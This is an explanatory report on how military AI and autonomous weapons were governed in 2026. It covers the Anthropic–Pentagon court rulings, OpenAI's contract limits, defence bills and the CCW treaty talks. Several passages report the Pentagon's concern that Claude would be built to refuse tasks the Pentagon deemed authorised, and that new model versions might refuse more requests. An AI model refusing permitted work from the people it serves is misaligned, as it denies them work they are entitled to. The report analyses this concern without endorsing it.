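A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader. PJ Media explains that it covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, whether or not they mean harm. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority also rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing the contract terms, not for its public statements.

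Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. His point that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude is also compatible with Lin's finding that the company could not enforce its weapons ban. Before delivery, the company can train a model to refuse certain requests, but it can't control what the military does with the model afterwards. The remaining danger is that a new version will refuse more requests than the old one. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before they use it. Those tests should reveal many such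 refusals, though probably not the rare ones.

Neither ruling settles whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons or how much human control the Pentagon must keep. Lin, too, accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier. So even if Anthropic had won both cases, it could not have made the Pentagon keep buying Claude on terms that included the ban.

Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in mid-November. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

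### OpenAI's terms and the threat to end contracts

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute with Anthropic peaked. In July, OpenAI published principles for its national security work. The principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe its Pentagon contracts as allowing "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". They also rule out mass domestic surveillance and "high-stakes automated decisions".

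These limits look very similar to the ones that got Anthropic excluded, but stricter in one respect. Anthropic barred *lethal* autonomous warfare, while OpenAI's sentence covers autonomous weapons of any kind. If "autonomous weapons systems" has the Pentagon's meaning, OpenAI's models may not direct a ship's gun under human supervision or even an automatic jammer, because the sentence makes no exception for defence. They could still help guide a drone towards a target that an operator had selected, since that drone is semi-autonomous.

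The scope of the limit depends largely on what "direct" means. A model that orders a weapon to fire clearly directs it. It is less clear whether a model directs a weapon by planning its route or by ranking possible targets for another program to choose from. The ban on high-stakes automated decisions might cover the ranking, but only if the choice that follows counts as automated.

If a contract forbids only those uses for which Pentagon policy requires human control, officials can loosen the contract by rewriting the policy. A ban that doesn't refer to the policy would still apply after such a change.

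In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI's agreement was said to include as "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence about the contract, because OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business his company was losing.

OpenAI may have succeeded where Anthropic failed partly because it claims less authority. In its principles, OpenAI states that companies should help to inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Hegseth mainly objected that Anthropic wanted a veto. But a ban in a signed contract restricts the Pentagon whatever the supplier says about its own role, so tone can't fully explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently.

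Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, puts more pressure on suppliers. One clause provides for ending contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use of their AI, so a single dispute would apparently not be enough. Ending a contract is milder than a supply-chain designation, because it does not necessarily stop other contractors from using the company's products in their military work.

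The difficult question is what counts as a restriction. If the clause covers only limits a company imposes beyond those in its contract, a supplier can avoid trouble by stating its limits before it signs. If the clause also covers limits in the contract, OpenAI's ban could count against the company whenever the Pentagon asked for a forbidden use. A cautious supplier might then set no limits, or sell the military only models it considers safe for any lawful use.

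### What the defence bills would require

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, and members often use it to change Pentagon policy. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the fiscal year 2027 act by 18 votes to nine. According to Arms Control Today, the draft's rules on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the rules are meant to govern autonomous weapons rather than stop them.

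| | 2023 directive | Senate committee's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping the weapon | A person must be able to stop a supervised weapon; others may operate without a supervisor | Systems must allow supervision, intervention and manual control |
| Senior review | Pentagon policy | Required by statute |
| Records | Monitoring after fielding | Also the data and logic behind each choice of target |
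| Failures | Retesting and correction | Also a central record of failures and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No rule | No use of AI to decide on a launch or detonation |

The second row could be the largest change. Under the directive, three officials can approve a weapon that nobody supervises, such as a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy. If every weapon must allow a person to supervise it and end an attack, that drone would be illegal for American forces unless its maker added a reliable communications link. A strict reading would also cause problems for ordinary homing missiles, because many can't be recalled after launch, so the definition of a covered system is important.

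The rule would be easy to meet for existing ship and base defences, whose operators can already stop them, but harder for a launcher supervised from another island. If jamming cut the link, "manual control" would be impossible, and the launcher might have to stop firing during an attack.

The committee would write the directive's review process into law. If the law keeps that process unchanged, supervised defensive weapons will stay exempt from senior review, and the Pentagon will need an act of Congress to widen the exemption. A law that copied the directive's scope would also leave out cyber tools, but rules for military AI in general could cover an AI agent that attacks computer networks.

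Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, sponsored the amendment on "ultimate human responsibility". It appears to be part of the same set of rules, because the committee also drew heavily on a bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The amendment would stop the Pentagon from abolishing senior review on its own, but the directive it would write into law has never required a person in the loop. A commander who switches on a gun and answers for the result could satisfy "ultimate human responsibility" without approving any of the shots. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore claim too much when they report that the amendment would in effect override the June order to rewrite the directive, by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

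The committee assigned the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without enough staff, the office could not test thoroughly or quickly, which would give officials who wanted a weapon in service a new reason to seek waivers.

The House passed its version of the FY 2027 defence policy bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Its main AI provisions deal with reporting problems and speeding up adoption. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme to track and correct incidents and weaknesses in AI systems across the department. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee's draft also included a framework to approve and use new AI models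 faster. These provisions would cover office software as well as weapons, but might not cover older automatic weapons such as Patriot, whose errors in 2003 involved conventional software.

Both bills would bind the Pentagon and would affect suppliers mainly through what it then had to ask of them. Like the directive, rules written for the Pentagon would not bind other agencies.

### A bill held up by other quarrels

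The Senate had not voted on its version of the bill by early December, for reasons that have little to do with autonomous weapons. On 14 July, Democrats blocked debate on the bill because of the war with Iran and the bill's total cost. Senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of starting debate, short of the 60 votes needed.

On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a large package that would keep the government funded after 11 December and might include the defence act. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the two parties were still arguing over whether to stop funding the war. Negotiators also had to reconcile the House and Senate texts, so the committee's rules on human judgement could change or disappear even if the act passed.

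If Congress does not pass the act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and the committees will have to start again. Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, could then revive the Senate committee's rules, which came largely from their own members, or write stricter ones. Trump could veto the result, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. They could begin without a new law by using the reports on approvals and waivers that earlier defence acts require.

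### Who should set the limit

Hegseth argued that the President and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that courts should review claims about national security, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what capabilities they have. The problem would grow with several suppliers. If a headquarters used four models, each with its own limits, its staff would have to remember which model could do which task, possibly during an attack.

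This is a good argument against letting companies decide, but it doesn't follow that the Pentagon should decide alone. Members of Congress are elected too, and a statute has at least as much democratic authority as a memo from the Secretary of Defense.

Anthropic's best argument is that the maker knows a product's faults. If an engine's manufacturer warned that it failed in extreme heat, an air force would be foolish to ignore the warning just because flying over deserts is legal. But the company knows much less about weapons than about its model, and it can't see how the military uses what it sells. Even without a veto, it could pass on most of what it knows by giving the Pentagon's testers and senior reviewers a full list of known failures. If officials ignored the list, the company could still refuse to sell. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

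Supplier limits also cover too little. They bind the military only while it uses that supplier's model, and a less cautious rival may be willing to take the supplier's place. They also do not apply to weapons that need no language model, such as the Harpy.

A statute would apply to all of these weapons, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive it only as far as Congress allowed. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to use the 2027 act to pass such a statute. The main objection is that legislators write slowly and often vaguely. The Senate committee kept the flexible phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon would largely be left to interpret. But precise technical limits based on today's missiles or software could be obsolete within a few years.

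Congress could avoid both faults by setting a few simple minimum requirements and leaving the tests and technical standards to the Pentagon. It could require, for example, that a person select the target whenever a weapon attacks people. This rule would not restrict automatic defence against missiles, and it would apply equally to Claude, whatever replaces it, and a sentry gun that runs on conventional software.

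## Treaty talks and other states' rules, 2013 to 2026

An act of Congress can bind the Pentagon but not Russia or China. Since 2014, governments have discussed an international rule on autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. In November 2026, they agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years but did not agree that it would be binding.

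### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on its own government's policy. The group argued that people should have meaningful control over each individual attack, not only over the decision to deploy a weapon. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where someone presses a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target. Article 36 later listed the requirements for such control: the weapon must be predictable, reliable and transparent; its user must have accurate information about the weapon and the surroundings; someone must be able to intervene in time; and someone must be accountable.

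The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account of human control in 2018, with two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the weapon's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the people who designed and deployed it. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one of those people must understand what the weapon can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. The Patriot system that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 seems to have failed both. Nobody had a reason to destroy the jet, and the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not realise that his order would let one fire.

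Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot, so a ship's automatic gun could satisfy both. The theory is looser than Article 36's original demand, at least if each interception counts as an attack. Governments that support "meaningful human control" can therefore disagree about whether a particular weapon is acceptable, much as they can under the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

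Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the CCW's members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. In 2019, the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. The principles set no minimum level of control. In its 2023 report, the group was more specific and advised states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

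### The Red Cross limits, applied to two guns

In 2021, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and on those that target people. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. It also wanted a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

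The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts two of these proposals into treaty language. One clause would ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. Another would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. These are much less likely than a civilian vehicle borrowed for military use to stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes.

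A ship's gun that shoots down missiles fits these limits well. Missiles are military objectives by nature, the gun reaches only a few kilometres, and a captain can switch it on for minutes at a time over open sea. The limit on scale is harder to apply. If the captain allowed five engagements and six missiles arrived, the limit would stop the gun from engaging the sixth without protecting anyone. The captain could instead count the whole attack as one operation and require a new decision before the next attack.

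Small boats are a harder case for the same gun. A fishing boat that an armed group has packed with explosives is a military objective because of its use, not its nature. The ICRC's clause would therefore bar a crew from letting the gun select such boats by itself, however fast they approached. The Pentagon's defensive exemption would allow this, because a boat is materiel.

The ICRC would ban a sentry gun that selects people as targets, even if it had a human supervisor and defended a base. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a gun would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police forces might adopt such guns and armed groups might acquire or modify them.

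The danger depends on who approaches the gun. If it distinguishes attackers from other people correctly 99% of the time, and one in 200 people who approach is an attacker, then out of 10,000 people it would fire at about 50 attackers and about 100 others. Two-thirds of its targets would be people it should have spared. In a sealed minefield where half of those who approached were attackers, that share would fall to 1%. The lower risk in such places is the best argument against a complete ban. The ICRC's side can reply that an army may move the gun from the minefield to a busy road without modifying it, and that even a real attacker may try to surrender.

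The ICRC's distinction depends on what a weapon's sensors are meant to detect. A weapon that selects tanks also kills their crews, and a tank whose crew has surrendered still looks like a tank. The ICRC claims only that the risk of an unlawful strike is significantly lower with such targets, which seems right.

### A declaration and a series of votes

The United States preferred voluntary commitments. In February 2023, it launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 states have since endorsed, including Britain, Israel and Ukraine but not Russia or China. Endorsing states commit to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them, train their users, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapon or limit targets.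 An early version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed in November 2023 omitted it.

Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, though they are not binding. In December 2023, the Assembly voted 152 to four, with 11 abstentions, to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. Russia and India were among the four. A year later, it voted 166 to three, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York.

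In November 2025, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution by 156 votes to five. The United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, opposed this one. It urged the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted for the committee's latest resolution, which, according to the ICRC, called for negotiations.

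Two related votes show how wording affects support. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 167 votes for a general resolution on military AI, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. A resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications received 118 votes, with nine against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had set out principles of human control in 2022. Those principles concerned actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, while the resolution covered whole communications systems and linked its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

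### What the experts drafted

From 2024 to 2026, the expert group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters in advance, or if it is used in a way that kills nobody. The draft leaves open whether states might later exclude certain types of system.

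The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It prohibits using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. States should also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out by itself. The weapon should stay within a defined perimeter, and it should not significantly change its own mission unless a person is involved. Somebody should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself.

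The draft gives no figures for these limits, so a commander would have to work out what they mean for each operation. A drone searching a city for trucks for a week would probably break them, because nobody could anticipate what it might hit on the last day. The Pentagon's directive is more permissive, since it only requires the weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intends.

One clause would have limited these weapons to attacking "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out an automatic sentry gun, which fires at people rather than objects. The ICRC treated the clause as equivalent to its own limit, military objectives by nature, and objected when the chair dropped the clause from the July 2026 draft.

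### The last session, September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus late on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that day that the definition applies to a system based on what it can do, not on its main function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them.

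A gun like Phalanx therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even if its crew keeps it in manual mode, and regardless of its defensive purpose. The chair also gave "specific group of targets" much the same meaning as the Pentagon's glossary does, which helps explain why the United States accepted the definition.

States weakened the text to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The narrower scope matters when police use a sentry gun, because human rights law usually governs police work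 and is stricter about killing than the law of war.

The final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement. Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate said that the wording on control and judgement creates no new legal standard, does not require constant direct control, and allows autonomous self-protection within limits that a person has authorised. She also said the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

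The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting held the following week, where governments explained what they wanted next. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. South Africa and Panama also wanted negotiations. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France could accept negotiations and was ready to settle for less.

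The United States asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India wanted enough time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and said each state should choose its own forms of control.

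### Two more years

By September, 76 states had said they supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy were CCW members, about 55% of the CCW's membership, which would have been enough under majority rule. Before the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

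The conference ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. Its members told the expert group to develop an instrument within two years and to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

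The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, which called only for "elements" of an instrument. But the opponents of a binding treaty gave up very little, because each of them can block the result in 2028, just as it could have blocked negotiations in 2026. In October 2025, Liu had predicted in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that negotiations might not begin until after 2026, even if the experts reached consensus.

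Treaty supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as campaigners and willing governments did to ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote. The Russian Foreign Ministry opposes parallel talks in New York because it considers the CCW, where all the key states developing these weapons take part, the only suitable forum. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

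A treaty without the main military powers would not bind them, though it might make the weapons harder to sell and use. The mine ban treaty had this effect for years, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia. This suggests that a ban on a useful weapon is weakest where members face an enemy that has not joined.

### Defensive systems and cyber tools

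None of the main proposals would ban a supervised gun that shoots down missiles. They differ mainly over weapons that target people.

| | Ship's gun against missiles | Sentry gun that selects people | Cyber tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposals | Allowed within limits | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | Allowed within limits | Doubtful, because of the "military objects" clause | Not mentioned |
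| Political Declaration | Allowed, with general duties | Allowed, with general duties | Covered if they are military AI |
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | Exempt from senior review | Needs senior review | Excluded |

Unlike the Pentagon's policy, the international proposals have no separate, lighter procedure for defensive weapons. Such a procedure is less necessary because a gun that defends a ship can easily meet limits on targets, time and area, while a drone that hunts vehicles would have difficulty meeting them. These limits also avoid arguments about whether a weapon is defensive, since an automatic gun on an advancing vehicle would have to meet the same limits on area as any other.

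The CCW draft could arguably cover a worm that destroys a power plant's machinery, since it includes systems that damage objects without killing anyone. But a bracketed phrase confines the definition to the scope of the CCW, whose protocols deal with physical weapons. The ICRC's proposed ban also suits weapons with physical sensors, because a person's physical presence does not trigger a worm. The Political Declaration comes closest to covering such a worm, since it applies to all military AI, but it is voluntary and does not mention worms that use conventional software.

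### Britain, China and other states

**Britain**'s 2017 military doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon met that definition, so ministers could truthfully say that the country had no autonomous weapons. Its more useful 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

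According to a press report in June 2026, Britain may let AI select targets. Britain's 2022 policy already allows a weapon to select targets within parameters set by people, so this would be a smaller change than it sounds. The change would be larger if the targets included people.

**China** proposed an even narrower definition in a 2018 paper for the expert group. It covers only weapons that are lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy would not qualify, since it attacks only certain emitters. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban using this definition would place almost no new limits on China.

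In 2022, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined in much the same way, from "acceptable" ones that people can suspend at any time. It accepted a far wider description for the purpose of the talks when it joined the consensus of September 2026, but this does not commit it to banning anything the description covers.

**Russia** agrees that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but it opposes any outside standard for that control. Its delegate argued in September that autonomous weapons can also reduce harm. This resembles the American position, but Russia has published nothing as detailed as the Pentagon's review requirements for these weapons.

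**Israel** has not published an equivalent of the directive either, although it makes both the Harpy and Iron Dome. Its diplomats have long said that existing law is sufficient, and they prefer the term "human judgement" to "human control".

**Ukraine** was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one in November, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. It does not appear to have published a general rule for its own forces, which are automating their weapons under the pressure of war. It could still want a rule that would also bind Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, later its defence minister, told reporters in January 2023 that fully autonomous attack drones were a logical and inevitable next step.

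**NATO** leaves weapons policy to its members, but in 2021 they agreed on principles for using AI in defence. These include reliability, traceability, explainability and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The expert group removed the terms reliability, traceability and explainability from its final text. Allies had already accepted them as policy, so they had little ground to call them unworkable, though some may not have wanted them as international obligations.

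### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and others argue that existing law covers these weapons, since an attacker's duties are the same whatever the weapon. A treaty written around current technology might soon be out of date. If autonomous weapons hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a broad ban could also lead to more deaths.

This is a good argument against a new rule that only repeats the old ones, but it is weaker against limits on time, area and targets, because lawyers disagree about what existing law requires there. The best evidence of this may be the American delegate's own request in September for more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. If government experts still need years to agree on that, a commander with a new drone can hardly be sure of the answer. Austria similarly warned of many different national interpretations.

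Supporters of a treaty also want to ban weapons that select people as targets, which clarifying existing law would not achieve. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, adds that governments should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. Giving them up becomes much more expensive once an army has bought thousands and trained its units to depend on them.

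The most difficult practical objection is verification, since a weapon's owner could change its software soon after an inspection, and few armies would let a rival look at the software. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. For every engagement, the weapon's control station would record the sensor data and the operator's commands. Software would compute a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and the state would deposit only the hash with an international body. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state would hand over the full record, and inspectors would check that it produced the same hash. The state could keep its records of other attacks secret.

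Random checks could make this a deterrent. If inspectors examined a random 5% of the records and a state had broken the rule in 40 engagements, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). But the hash proves only that nobody changed the record after depositing it. A state could record a false approval at the time, fail to log the attack, or refuse to open its records during a war.

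A time limit would be easier to check than a rule requiring human approval. If a drone with an agreed limit of two hours hits a truck five hours after launch, the other side may be able to prove the violation from radar tracks. It would have no similar evidence of whether a person approved the strike.

A treaty can also work without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have used such lasers widely. But armies had little need for these lasers, while autonomous weapons solve urgent problems such as jamming and mass attacks. A state would therefore be more tempted to cheat, and more afraid that its enemies were cheating.
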